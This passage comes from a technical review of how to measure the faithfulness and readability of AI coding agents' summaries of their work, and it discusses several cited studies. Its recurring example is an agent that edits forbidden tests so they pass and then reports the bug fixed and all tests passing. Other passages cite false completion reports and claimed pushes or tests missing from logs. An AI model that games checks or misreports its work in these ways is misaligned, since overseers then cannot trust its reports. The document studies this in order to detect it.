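Splitting also takes judgement. "Fixed the parser bug" asserts both that the agent edited the parser and that the bug is gone, and the log supports only the first:

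| Claim | Type | Matching event | Supported by the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the parser | Action | 4 | Yes |
| The parser bug is gone | Outcome | None | No, the tests passed only after the agent edited them |
| All tests pass | Outcome | 10 or none | No, only the parser tests ran |
| The agent committed the change | Action | 12 | Yes |

### Three measures

The omission rate is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

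omission rate = 1 − (events matched by at least one claim) / (events in the log)

In the parser session, "Fixed the parser bug" matches event 4 and "Committed" matches event 12. "All tests pass" could match event 10 (the last test run) or no event, since no run covered all the tests. The omission rate is therefore 1 − 3/12 = 0.75 if it matches event 10 and 1 − 2/12 = 0.83 if it matches none.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich let each claim match at most one event. A more generous rule would let "Fixed the parser bug" cover both parser edits, which would lower the rate from 0.75 to 0.67. Letting the claim also cover event 9 would lower the rate to 0.58, the best score, but only by counting the forbidden edit as reported.

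The unsupported-claim rate looks at the summary from the other side:

unsupported-claim rate = (claims with no supporting evidence in the log) / (all claims)

The rate of unsupported claims is 2/4 for the claims in the table. If "Fixed the parser bug" is kept as one claim and the checker accepts it as a description of the edits, the rate is 1/3. An agent could also lower the rate by adding trivial true claims. Adding "Read the issue" and "Viewed the diff" to the report would change 2/4 to 2/6 without removing either unsupported claim. The list of unsupported claims is therefore more useful than the rate.

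Recoverability is how well someone can reconstruct the log's actions from the summary alone. In the study, a model read each report and listed the actions it implied, using six types: reading, writing, executing, network access, orchestrating (managing task lists and sub-agents) and other. The score compares the number of actions of each type in the reconstruction, rₖ, with the number in the log, nₖ. The usual formula for such a comparison is:

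F1 = 2 · Σₖ min(rₖ, nₖ) / (Σₖ rₖ + Σₖ nₖ)

The parser log has five reads, three writes and four executions, counting the commit as an execution. A reader of the closing report would infer one write and two executions, so F1 is 2 · 3/(3 + 12) = 0.4. This is higher than the share of the log the reader recovers, which is three of the twelve actions, or 25%. The score would be the same if the agent had obeyed and edited the parser in event 9, because either edit is a write.

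### Reports from 5,851 coding sessions

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while working in their own repositories. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treated the last message in each session as the agent's report.

Mean omission over the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log was 0.906 (median 0.949), so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Omission is high mostly because reports contain far fewer claims than sessions contain actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session cannot score below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93.

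Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that reports must be shorter than logs, and are interested in how much shorter they are and what they leave out. But they don't give separate omission rates for different kinds of action, even though they identified 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. A reviewer would learn more from the share of those commands that the reports mentioned than from the overall omission rate.

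Mean recoverability was an F1 of 0.202 over 5,289 sessions, with a median of 0.143. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log, which is probably too generous. If every action in a reconstruction is correct, an F1 of 0.202 means the reader recovered only 11% of the actions. But the model had instructions not to list actions merely because a competent agent would plausibly have taken them. A developer who knows that agents read files before editing them could guess many of the missing reads and score higher without learning anything more from the report.

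Omission from the reports was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines. The difference is statistically significant but far too small to serve as a warning sign of poor work. The paper's abstract says that neither omission nor recoverability depended on whether the session later needed correction, but the results don't support this. They show a small dependence for omission, and the paper tests recoverability only against how far the agent departed from its plan.

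Of the claims in the reports, 63% were about actions, 32% about outcomes and 5% about non-actions. Outcome claims are the hardest to check, because the log has to contain an action that verified the outcome. One report said "All tests pass", but the only commands the agent ran in that session were text searches through test files. Another said that the agent had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push. A third said that the agent had created a pull request, but the log showed only commands that inspected the results of automated checks and files related to them. Other reports gave numbers that nothing in the log could confirm, such as 62 new tests.

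### Drift toward the plan

Agents often announce a plan before they act. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether the final report resembles that plan more than it resembles the log. They reduced all three to sequences of the six action types and compared them by their longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest sequence found in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Two measures follow, where |plan| and |report| are the lengths of the sequences:

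divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / |plan|

repair index = LCS(report, plan) / |report| − LCS(report, log) / |report|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but it reads twice, edits and doesn't run the tests. The plan is read-write-execute and the log is read-read-write, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The agent's report, "Edited the file. All tests pass", becomes write-execute. Both actions match the plan but only the write matches the log, so the repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the log, and a negative one means the reverse.

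In the 2,327 sessions with all three sequences, the index had a median of 0 and a mean of 0.105, and 38.7% of the values were positive, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions with the highest divergence, most reports were closer to the abandoned plan than to the log. After adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences, 95% of the effect remained. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift toward the plan as execution departs from it.

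Part of this relationship follows from the definitions, however. If divergence is 0, the whole plan occurs in the log in the right order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The index then cannot be positive, whatever the agent writes. In general,

repair index ≤ divergence × |plan| / |report|

At the median lengths of six planned steps and four claims, the index can be at most 1.5 times the divergence. This ceiling rises with divergence, and adjusting for length does not remove it. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the effect is real, because any rise that remained in these mismatched sessions would come from the formula.

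The program could also have exaggerated the effect because it classified plans and reports by their wording, but log entries by tool and command. If the agent ran the tests and the program misclassified "check the tests" as reading in both the plan and the report, that error would make the report look more like the plan than like the log.

The result also depends on the formula: the index was positive in 38.7% of sessions, but in 73.1% with a symmetric measure of similarity. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich prefer the version above because the symmetric one penalizes any comparison between a short report and a long log. They point out that with about four claims per report, the index can take only a few values. It is uncertain, too, what counts as the plan. In sessions with both a formal task list and plans in prose, the two agreed with an F1 of only 0.275.

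The six types are too coarse to show the drift in the parser session. Suppose the agent had planned to read the code, edit the parser, run the full test suite and commit. That plan is read-write-execute-execute, which occurs in the log in that order because running the parser tests has the same type as running the full suite. Divergence and the repair index are therefore both 0, even though the agent ran only the parser tests and "All tests pass" describes the full run it had planned.

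### How well the model judged the claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked two of the model-based steps by hand. The first, extracting plans, passed with an F1 of 0.814, above the threshold of 0.75 that they had set beforehand. The model listed 171 planned steps from 50 passages, and 33 of them were not in the text, for a precision of 0.807. In 41 of the passages, it missed no clearly stated intention. The F1 combines these two shares, which is slightly unusual because the first counts planned steps and the second counts passages.

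The second step, judging whether the log supports a claim, failed. A person judged 99 claims without seeing the model's verdicts:

| Person's verdict | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model and the person agreed on 55 claims, but chance alone would produce agreement on 45, so κ is only 0.185. The model's errors also mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person had rejected (59%), and rejected 19% of those the person had accepted. A lenient judge is particularly bad for review because it passes claims that the check is meant to catch.

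The person's verdicts are also open to doubt. In an earlier round that allowed the verdict "partial", 77% of the judgements were "partial". Many claims are evidently hard to judge, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between two people.

The model and the rules together flagged 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from this figure, and regard it as a lower bound because the judge was lenient. That is plausible, though the rules could also flag true claims. If they count reading a file as touching it, they would flag an agent that read the config and truthfully said it had not modified the file.

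The finding on omission still holds. The matching used the judge's verdicts, but a lenient judge adds matches, which makes the measured omission rate too low. The judge also wrongly rejected a few claims, which could make the rate too high, but even with perfect matching the rate for a typical session could not fall below 0.93. Recoverability depends only on the model that reconstructed the log, not on the judge.

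The finding of drift toward the plan is less secure. It relies on plan extraction, which passed its check, and on claim extraction, for which the paper describes no separate check. The problem with the formula also affects this finding. How often agents' reports make unsupported claims is still unknown.

### Weighting omissions by what they hide

The parser report has an omission rate of 0.75 or 0.83, which makes it more complete than the average report in the study, yet it does not reveal either deviation. By comparison, another report on the same session reads, "Edited the parser tests. Did not run the full suite." The first claim matches event 9, but the second matches no event because it describes something the agent did not do.

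| Measure | Original report | Alternative report | Study average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission rate (lower is better) | 0.75 or 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Recoverability (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Deviations disclosed | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not measured |

The alternative does worse than the original on both measures, although it contains everything the reviewer most needs to know. An omission rate is therefore of little use for review unless it takes account of what was omitted. One way to do so is to give each event a weight:

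weighted omission = 1 − (total weight of matched events) / (total weight of all events)

Whether this helps depends on the weights. Suppose events that change files or the repository count 1 and all others count 0, so that only events 4, 7, 9 and 12 matter. The original report mentions two of them and scores 0.5, while the alternative mentions three and scores 0.75, so the worse report still ranks higher. If event 9 counts 10 because the user had forbidden it, the original scores 0.85 and the alternative 0.23. The weights have to reflect the user's instructions as well as the kind of action.

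Even so, weights cannot account for the failure to run the full suite, because it left no event to weight. For a test with known deviations, it is simpler to list them all, including missing actions, and count how many the summary discloses, but someone has to find the deviations first. In everyday use, a program could report separate omission rates for irreversible commands, failed checks and edits to files that the instructions mention.

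### False completion reports

A summary can also be misleading as a whole, by presenting a task as done when the agent did not do it as asked. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, call this "agent completion unfaithfulness" and define it with two yes-or-no judgements. For an instruction x, a trace τ and a final report R:

- exec(x, τ) is 1 if the trace supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 otherwise.
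- report(x, R) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

A report is a false completion report if exec(x, τ) = 0 and report(x, R) = 1. An agent produces one, for example, when it cannot open the required file and guesses its contents, or when it uses a different source without saying so. An agent that reports the failure or discloses the substitute is faithful under this definition. The definition does not depend on whether the agent intended to deceive.

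In the parser session, for example, the agent broke both of the user's conditions, so exec is 0, but its closing report implies that the work is finished, so report is 1. Unlike the omission rate, this test takes the instructions into account. However, it gives only one result for the whole session, so it does not identify the misleading sentence. It would also count a report as faithful if the agent admitted that it had failed but invented a test result.

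Deciding the value of exec can take as much work as reviewing the full log. Xu and colleagues avoided most of this work by using tasks that the agent could not complete as required, for example because a file was missing. They knew in advance that exec was 0, so they only had to read the final reports. In an ordinary session, the value of exec is not known in advance.

They ran three fairly small open models and labelled 940 of 3,210 sessions as false completions. They resampled sessions to balance the two classes, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often false completions occur. The rate depended on the agent's instructions. On the test tasks, Qwen3-8B made false completion reports in 73.6% of sessions with a neutral prompt and 33.1% with a prompt that asked it to report its limitations. For Gemma3-12B, the rate fell from 57.9% to 37.7%. Anyone comparing the reports of two agents should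 therefore give both the same instructions about reporting.

### When a model grades the summary

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a model to grade how faithful a summary is. The κ of 0.185 is a good reason to ask whether people have checked the model's grades.

The highest scores come from *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026). Two models shortened 283,260 reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer, to about 14% and 9% of their length. A third model, gpt-oss-120B, compared each short version with the original and rated about 98% of them faithful. The paper reports no human check of these ratings.

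The ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the grader's instructions allowed summaries to omit false starts and redundant exploration. A reviewer of an agent's log may need to see a false start, such as the two failed test runs before the agent edited the tests. The grader also scored coverage of the essential steps, but the results include only the scores for faithfulness and for support of the answer.

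These two scores can be far apart. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader rated over 99% of the short versions faithful but found that only about 86% supported the correct answer, although all the original traces had reached it. A short version can evidently be rated faithful because it adds nothing false, even if it no longer leads to the conclusion.

*TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its grader, GPT-5, with human experts. The system it describes shortens agents' traces, diagnoses the failures and writes a report covering many sessions. Six experts, who did not know which system had written each report, scored twelve reports on structure, error analysis, root causes, suggestions and overall usefulness. GPT-5 gave every report a higher score than the experts did, averaging 85 out of 100 compared with their 66. The gap for a single report ranged from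 2 to 41 points.

Yang and colleagues stress that the experts' rankings and GPT-5's are closely aligned. The rankings are identical for two of the three kinds of task. For the third, the experts preferred one report to another by 74 to 53, but GPT-5 scored the other slightly higher, by 89.3 to 88.0. GPT-5's scores may therefore help to pick the best of several systems, but they don't show whether a report is good enough to rely on. The experts and GPT-5 graded only the final reports, and nobody tested whether the shortened traces behind those reports were faithful to the logs.

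Summaries that replace an agent's older history raise the same issue. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 graded such summaries from 79 tasks from 0 to 5, citing evidence from the trace for every score. Training the agent to summarize raised the average score from 3.30 to 3.52, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.02 to 0.42.

Each grading ran three times, which reduces random variation but would not correct consistent leniency, and the paper describes no human check. Agents with better-rated summaries completed more tasks, but that is not evidence that the summaries would help a reviewer. The rubric is still closer to a reviewer's needs than a single verdict of "faithful", because it has separate scores for whether the summary preserves the user's requirements, the current state of the work and the history of failures. One recurring fault that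 Li and colleagues describe, also present in the parser report, is treating passing tests as proof of completion when the work still violates an explicit requirement.

The false completion sessions test graders more directly, because people had labelled the sessions. Xu and colleagues gave two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, the task and the final report, with or without the full trace. The models' F1 for identifying false completions ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. Adding the trace raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score for all three agents, but for one agent it lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 0.70 to 0.62. Both models are well behind current ones, so a newer grader might do better.

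A check of a new grader should include summaries with known omissions and unsupported claims, and it should report separate error rates for sound and unsound claims. When unsound claims are rare, overall agreement can be high even if the grader misses all of them.

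## Readability: simplicity, comprehension and reading time

The parser session's closing report is eight words long and takes a few seconds to read, but it gives the reader a false idea of the session.

People use "readability" to mean how simple an abstraction is, how well its readers understand the session, or how long they take to read it. A program can compute simplicity from the abstraction alone, but measuring understanding and reading time requires an experiment with readers.

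### Simplicity of the abstraction

The most basic measure of simplicity is size, meaning the number of nodes in a process map, steps in a sequence or words in a summary.

Control-flow complexity, a measure by Jorge Cardoso, reflects how many alternatives the reader of a map has to keep in mind. Every point where the process branches adds to the total:

- A choice of exactly one out of n branches adds n.
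- A split into parallel branches, all of which the process follows, adds 1.
- A split where the process may follow any combination of n branches adds 2ⁿ − 1, the number of possible combinations.

Structuredness is the share of a map's nodes that belong to properly nested blocks of branches. In a fully structured map, every split has a matching join, much as every opening bracket has a closing one.

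The compression ratio is the length of the abstraction divided by the length of the log, so a lower ratio means a shorter abstraction.

Four versions of the parser session have these sizes and complexities:

| Version | Nodes or steps | Arrows | Control-flow complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the events | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Map of the phases | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Nine phases in a line | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Nine steps labelled with target and outcome | 9 | 8 | 0 |

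Merging the events into phases more than halves the size of the map but leaves its control-flow complexity at 3, because both maps have one three-way choice after a test run. A reader of the phase map has fewer names to learn but the same number of alternatives to follow.

The last two versions score the same, although only the one with targets and outcomes shows that the agent edited the tests. Structural measures ignore what the labels mean, so they can't distinguish an informative sequence from an uninformative one.

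Complexity also depends on how someone draws the map. In the map of the events, the agent can leave a test run by reading the tests, editing them or viewing the diff. These three options share one split but lead to different places, so the blocks don't nest. The split can be redrawn as two choices, first whether to edit the tests and run them again, then whether to read them and return to the parser. The new map allows exactly the same sessions. It is simpler by structuredness, because it is fully structured, but less simple by control-flow complexity, which rises to 4.

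The compression ratio depends on the unit. Both nine-step sequences have a ratio of 9/12, or 0.75, when measured in events. The phase labels contain 9 words and the more informative labels 21, compared with 31 for the recorded actions in the log, so the ratios in words are 0.29 and 0.68. A real log would also contain the files that the agent read and the output of its commands, perhaps thousands of words. Both ratios would then be close to zero, so the twelve extra words in the more informative labels would make little difference for a long session.

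### Whether simpler means easier to understand

A low compression ratio is not evidence that anyone understands the shortened trace. *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization* (Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen) describes an algorithm that shrinks traces of running programs to as little as 0.5% of their original size. The algorithm's developers measured how much it removed, but not whether what remained helped anyone understand the program.

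*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) offers some evidence that shorter code is easier to understand. People wrote a small program with a coding agent, and those whose finished code had fewer lines and fewer comments understood it better. But the researchers did not assign people to long or short code, so the length may not have caused the difference. People who understood their program well may also have kept it short. The result may not hold for a process map, where a reader follows arrows instead of instructions.

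Cornelissen and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Quante in which 25 students had to find where two programs implemented certain features. Only the experimental group had graphs made from data recorded while the programs ran. The graphs saved time and improved the answers for one program, but neither difference was significant for the other, which was a quarter of the size. Cornelissen and colleagues suspect that students were overloaded because the smaller program came with three graphs instead of one. If so, the number of diagrams someone has to combine may matter more than the size of the program. The experiment can't test this, because it used only two programs and they differed in other ways as well.

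### How a comprehension experiment works

In a comprehension experiment, researchers write a fixed set of questions about a trace and an answer key. Participants answer the questions using one version of the trace, and the researchers record how long each answer takes. Graders then score the answers, ideally without knowing which version each participant used.

The simplest design gives each version to a different group. The groups need similar skills, so researchers try to balance them by assigning people at random or matching them on experience. Alternatively, each participant can read both versions and be compared with themselves, which cancels out differences in skill and reading speed. But reading a trace once makes it easier to understand the second time, so each participant needs a different trace for each version.

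This makes counterbalancing necessary. Half the participants start with one version and half with the other, and every trace appears equally often in each version. Otherwise an easier trace, or practice gained in the first half, could be mistaken for an advantage of one version.

The answer key for questions about an abstraction has to come from the log. Suppose one question is whether the agent ran the full test suite, and the closing report says it did. A reader of the report would answer yes, and a key written from the report would count that as correct even if the log showed otherwise. Such a key would measure how well the reader understood the report, not the session.

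The answer options should also include "cannot tell", counted separately from wrong answers. The phase sequence doesn't show edits to the tests, so a reader who answers "cannot tell" when asked about them has understood it correctly. That reader may then open the log, while one who is wrongly certain has no reason to check it.

### Experiments with traces of ordinary programs

Programmers had recorded traces that were too long to read before AI agents existed. The parts of a running program call each other thousands of times, and a trace can list every call. Cornelissen and colleagues surveyed 21 techniques for displaying such traces and found that their developers had almost always evaluated them with case studies. The researchers then ran what they describe as the first controlled experiment to measure the benefit.

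The 34 participants, mostly doctoral and master's students in computer science, had to understand Checkstyle, a program that checks whether code follows style rules. Half used Eclipse, an ordinary programming environment. The other half also had Extravis, a tool that shows a trace in two linked views. One view is a circle that shows which parts of the program call each other, and the other is a timeline of the calls. The two traces contained 31,260 and 17,126 calls.

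The participants had 90 minutes for eight open questions worth up to four points each. Checkstyle's lead developer reviewed the answer key. Two graders independently marked the answers of five participants, and their totals for each participant differed by at most one point out of 32.

The group with Extravis took an average of 59.9 minutes on the first six questions, 22% less than the 77.0 minutes taken by the group without it. The group with Extravis also scored 43% higher, averaging 17.9 out of 24 compared with 12.5. Both differences were statistically significant.

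However, the control group had no trace. The experiment shows the benefit of having a trace and a viewing tool in addition to the code. It doesn't compare an abstraction with a raw trace, so it is not evidence that people understand a session better from a shortened version than from the full log. Cornelissen and colleagues acknowledge that the Extravis group had more data, but they wanted to reproduce normal working conditions, and they argue that nobody could have navigated the traces without a tool.

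The Extravis study left out the last two questions because three participants had not finished them. The control group was faster and scored higher on one of them. Including the average scores for both questions reduces Extravis's advantage from 43% to about 32%, which is still large.

The one question on which Extravis users did worse was about how the program handles errors, and it didn't name a place to start. Cornelissen and colleagues think these users didn't know what to look for in the trace, and conclude that such a tool works best when people have a definite goal. Reviewers have such a goal when they check whether an agent edited the tests, but when they only want to know whether anything went wrong, they are closer to the participants who struggled.

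In *Comparing Trace Visualizations for Program Comprehension through Controlled Experiments*, Fittkau, Finke and colleagues showed two groups the same trace without the source code. One group used Extravis and the other used ExplorViz, which draws the program as a city, with its parts as buildings and the calls between them as lines. Extravis shows every part at the start, and users close what they don't need. ExplorViz starts with an overview, and users open the districts that interest them.

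The first experiment used PMD, another program for checking code, with a trace of about 421,000 calls. The replication used Babsi, a small app written by students, whose trace had 388 calls.

| Program | Participants analysed | Minutes, Extravis | Minutes, ExplorViz | Score, Extravis | Score, ExplorViz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMD | 24 | 47.7 | 34.3 | 8.4 of 18 | 13.6 of 18 |
| Babsi | 47 | 31.6 | 29.1 | 9.4 of 22 | 13.0 of 22 |

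For PMD, users of ExplorViz took 28% less time and scored 61% higher. For Babsi, they scored 39% higher, but the times differed by only 8%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). How a trace is displayed may therefore affect reading time mainly when the trace is long, although the two programs and the two groups of students also differed in other ways.

Fittkau and colleagues developed ExplorViz themselves, which is a reason for some caution. Their precautions included adapting the questions from the earlier experiment, hiding from the graders which tool each participant had used, and switching off ExplorViz features that Extravis lacked.

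They also excluded participants who scored less than three points. Two of these never pressed the button in Extravis that displays the full trace, so they saw only 0.02% of it. Excluding them makes sense for comparing the displays, but it removes evidence about readability, because a reviewer who overlooks the same button will also miss most of the session.

The screen recordings show how people misread Extravis. Some users confused the colours for incoming and outgoing calls. Others divided the timeline into sections and skipped some, because the tool didn't mark which ones they had viewed. They also missed single calls in a long trace because the timeline draws each as a thin line. A display that gives every event equal space would make one forbidden edit among a thousand events similarly easy to miss.

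### Experiments with agents' traces

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a small comprehension experiment on agents' traces. The experiment compared the AgentGUI interface with the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent the researchers used. AgentGUI shows a session in several tabs, including a feed that styles each type of event differently, a chart of how long each activity took, a console and a list of files. Both interfaces gave access to the same kinds of information, so the experiment tested how they organized it.

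The agent had worked on two research tasks, training an image classifier and improving a prompt for medical exam questions. The researchers used two sessions of each task, each 19 to 40 minutes long, and wrote 14 or 15 questions about each session. The questions covered what the agent did overall, how it spent its time, which files it produced, which terminal commands it ran and what problems occurred during the run.

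Eight people took part. Each used AgentGUI to answer questions about one session and the dashboard to answer questions about a session from the other task. Four started with AgentGUI, and two people read each session in each interface.

With AgentGUI, the average time per question fell 38%, from 145 to 90 seconds (p = 0.023), and the share of correct answers rose from 80% to 93% (p = 0.031). Participants were faster on all five types of question, but the difference was significant only for questions about how the agent spent its time (59 seconds faster, p = 0.008) and about its output files (74 seconds faster, p = 0.023).

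The p-values come from swapping the labels of the two interfaces within participants and counting how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. With eight participants there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to do this, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. The questions about time reached this minimum, which is possible only if all eight participants were faster with AgentGUI. This is unsurprising, because AgentGUI has a chart of the time spent on each activity, while users of the dashboard had to work it out from timestamps.

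The gain in accuracy is less certain. Zhao and colleagues note that a low score of 50% with the dashboard influenced it. If this was one participant's score, the other seven averaged about 84% with the dashboard, and excluding it would shrink the gain from 13 points to perhaps nine. The researchers also removed one question that had no correct answer and accepted additional answers for two others. Such corrections are normal, but each can shift the averages in a study this small.

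Most of the questions apparently tested whether people could find information, and the participants received hints about where to look. Being able to find information is useful for a developer with a specific question, but testing it doesn't show whether readers would notice a problem nobody had asked about. The sessions contained at least one such problem. In one attempt at the prompt task, the agent wrote answers from the practice questions into its final prompt, although its instructions forbade this. The results don't include the number of readers who noticed.

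*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a summary with the log it came from, which the earlier experiments did not do. Its system summarizes a team of agents' work in three layers. The top layer shows the plans and their progress, the middle layer shows the steps taken for each planned action, and the bottom layer shows the log entries. A reader can click from a summary down to the entries behind it. The control version showed only the log, in chronological order.

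Twelve developers of such systems each examined two failed attempts to answer a research question, one using the log and the other using the layered summary. They had 20 minutes per attempt to find out what had gone wrong. They reported an average of 2.25 failures with the log and 3.67 with the layered summary, a significant difference (p < 0.05). The layers helped them most in finding faulty plans and planned actions that the agents had skipped, which one participant said he had never realized could happen.

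Because everyone had the same 20 minutes, the experiment didn't measure reading time. It didn't measure accuracy either, since Sheng and colleagues had no list of the actual failures. They asked participants to support each reported failure with evidence from the session, but a participant can find evidence for a harmless action too. The rise from 2.25 to 3.67 could therefore include false alarms as well as real failures.

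Participants also agreed more often when they used the summary, with all three people who examined a case reporting the same failure 58% of the time, compared with 20% for the log. Sheng and colleagues interpret this as better alignment in participants' judgements. That may be right, but the summary also marks plans and steps as completed or failed, using information from a language model. If the model's information had caused a step to be wrongly marked as failed, all three people might have reported it. A test with deliberately planted failures would show whether participants agreed on the real failure or on the model's mistake.

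*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws a bug-fixing agent's session as a graph of its thoughts, actions and results, with labeled connections. Five computer science researchers used it on a sample session and rated their agreement with statements about it from 1 to 5. All five gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that it was more efficient than reading raw logs, but the evaluation contains no performance data, and nobody timed them using the graph or the logs. Their ratings of whether a user could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5.

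Sajadi and colleagues wanted feedback on the design, and their study worked well for that purpose. They do not claim statistical validation. Participants asked for short summaries on the nodes, which had labels such as "T0" and "A0". A graph with such labels can score well on every structural measure even though readers must open each node to find out what it stands for.

### Why a short reading time is ambiguous

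Reading time alone doesn't show whether people finished quickly because an abstraction was clear or because they skimmed it. In the Checkstyle experiment, eight members of the control group had already exceeded the 90 minutes when they reached the last question. They spent about as long on it as the other group. Cornelissen and colleagues attribute this partly to haste, which they suspect also lowered the scores, so the similar times don't show that both groups found the question equally easy.

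A long time spent in a tool is also ambiguous. Participants who had Extravis estimated that they spent 70% of their time in it. Cornelissen and colleagues do not treat this as a sign of success, because an earlier study found that people may use a feature heavily out of frustration.

Researchers therefore need to report both time and accuracy. A combined score, such as correct answers per minute, goes up when readers skim, as long as the time saved outweighs the errors. AgentGUI improved both measures, and its combined score would be 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the dashboard. But someone who guessed at yes-or-no questions and spent five seconds on each would average six correct answers per minute, nearly ten times as many as the careful readers of AgentGUI.

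It is safer to report accuracy and time separately, and to compare times only for correct answers or only when accuracy is similar. Even then, the questions that readers of one version answer correctly may be the easier ones. Comparing times question by question avoids most of this problem.

Reading time must also include any time the reader spends in the log. If a reader finishes the phase sequence in ten seconds and then spends five minutes in the log to find out what the third Patch was, the reading time is five minutes and ten seconds. Timing only the abstraction would make the phase sequence look faster to read than one with informative labels, even though the reader had to consult the log to understand it.

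Sensors can show more directly whether people skimmed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded participants' gaze, mouse use and keyboard use while they worked with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a visible failure, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed a set of hidden checks. From these recordings, researchers can tell whether a participant never looked at the faulty line or looked at it and thought it was fine. An abstraction that is faster to read would help in the first case, but the second needs one that explains more.

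### Why ratings cannot replace performance

Ratings are easy to collect and useful for finding out what annoys people, but they are weak evidence of comprehension. The experiments with ordinary programs show why, because they included both ratings and comprehension scores.

In the PMD experiment, ExplorViz users scored 61% higher than Extravis users, but the two groups gave similar ratings of how well they had come to understand the program. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the average rating was 3.15 with ExplorViz and 3.42 with Extravis, a small difference compared with the variation between people. Someone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the two tools were about equally good.

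People can also rate a task as harder and still do better on it. On the first Checkstyle question, which asked for the main stages of a run, the Extravis group rated the task harder than the control group did (1.65 compared with 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 4) but scored slightly higher (2.9 points compared with 2.6). Seeing more of what a program does can make a question feel harder because it reveals more details to consider.

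This matters for summaries of agents' work, where the opposite is likely to happen. The parser session's closing report makes the session look simple by leaving out everything that complicated it. Readers would probably rate it as clear and feel confident, since nothing in it gives them a reason to doubt.

The confidence ratings in the DiLLS study have the same weakness. They rose from 3.42 out of 5 with the log to 4.50 with the layered summary, but without a list of the real failures, nobody can tell whether the increase was justified. With such a list, the researchers could compare confidence on correct and wrong answers. A good abstraction should raise confidence mainly on the correct ones.

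### How developers read agents' output

Participants in these experiments had to read to answer questions, but developers at work can decide how much to read, and many read little. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for their jobs, all but one of them several times a week. The developers rarely watched the log while the agent worked, and those who did mostly glanced at it.

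They reviewed the result afterwards, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe several shortcuts they used:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything that looked wrong.
- In unfamiliar areas, they trusted the agent because they could not judge its work.

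Each of the first three would fail on the parser session. A plan to edit the parser and run all the tests would look fine, the tests pass because the agent changed them, and the closing report contains nothing that looks wrong. A developer who combined all three would trust the session more without learning anything more about the forbidden edit.

Some developers were much more thorough. One read and approved every line when working on a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know what the code did. Another asked the agent to diagram how data moved through large changes, and used the diagram to check whether the main components were in place. The diagram is an abstraction by the same agent that made the changes, so an error in the agent's understanding could appear in both.

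These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is one reason they rarely watched the logs. Developers have more to check when sessions last for hours, but they also have more reason to skim.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), by contrast, found that developers usually followed the agent's work live and, after 75% of its responses, read the changes or the explanations. They preferred the changes. One possible reason for the difference is that researchers watched these developers work, whereas Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on what people said about their habits. People may read more carefully when watched. The tasks and tools also differed, so neither study gives a general rate at which developers read what agents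 produce.

How people review changes is also correlated with how well they understand the program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, agent users who reviewed the changes to each file understood their program better than those who accepted everything automatically. Participants chose how to review, so part of this difference may come from differences between the participants themselves. Even the careful reviewers understood less, on average, than people who used a chatbot instead of an agent.

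An experiment that tells people to study an abstraction and then tests them shows how much they can learn from it. To measure how much people learn from it in ordinary work, researchers could give them a typical task, such as deciding whether to accept the agent's changes, and let them stop reading whenever they like. The software would record how long they took to decide and which events they opened. Researchers would then hide the trace and ask questions about it.

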